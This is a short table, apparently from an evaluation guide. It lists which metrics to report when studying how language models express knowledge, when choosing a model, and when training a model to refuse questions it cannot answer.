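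| Purpose | What to report | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Studying how well models express knowledge | Precision with and without refusals, the known share and all six counts. For a training method, use the original model's list throughout. For unrelated models, add the score on shared questions and the number of them. | A stricter list or a retrieval step can raise precision even if expression hasn't improved. |
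| Choosing a model to use | Shares of right, wrong and refused answers on questions like those users will ask, and a net score with a penalty that fits the cost of an error. Test the whole system, including any retrieval. | The best model may change with the penalty, so show the result for more than one. |
| Training a model to refuse | Shares of known and unknown questions refused, and wrong answers on known questions, before and after training. Add the Refusal Index if the test set is large. | More refusals may only reflect general caution. Include a model that refuses everything as a baseline. |
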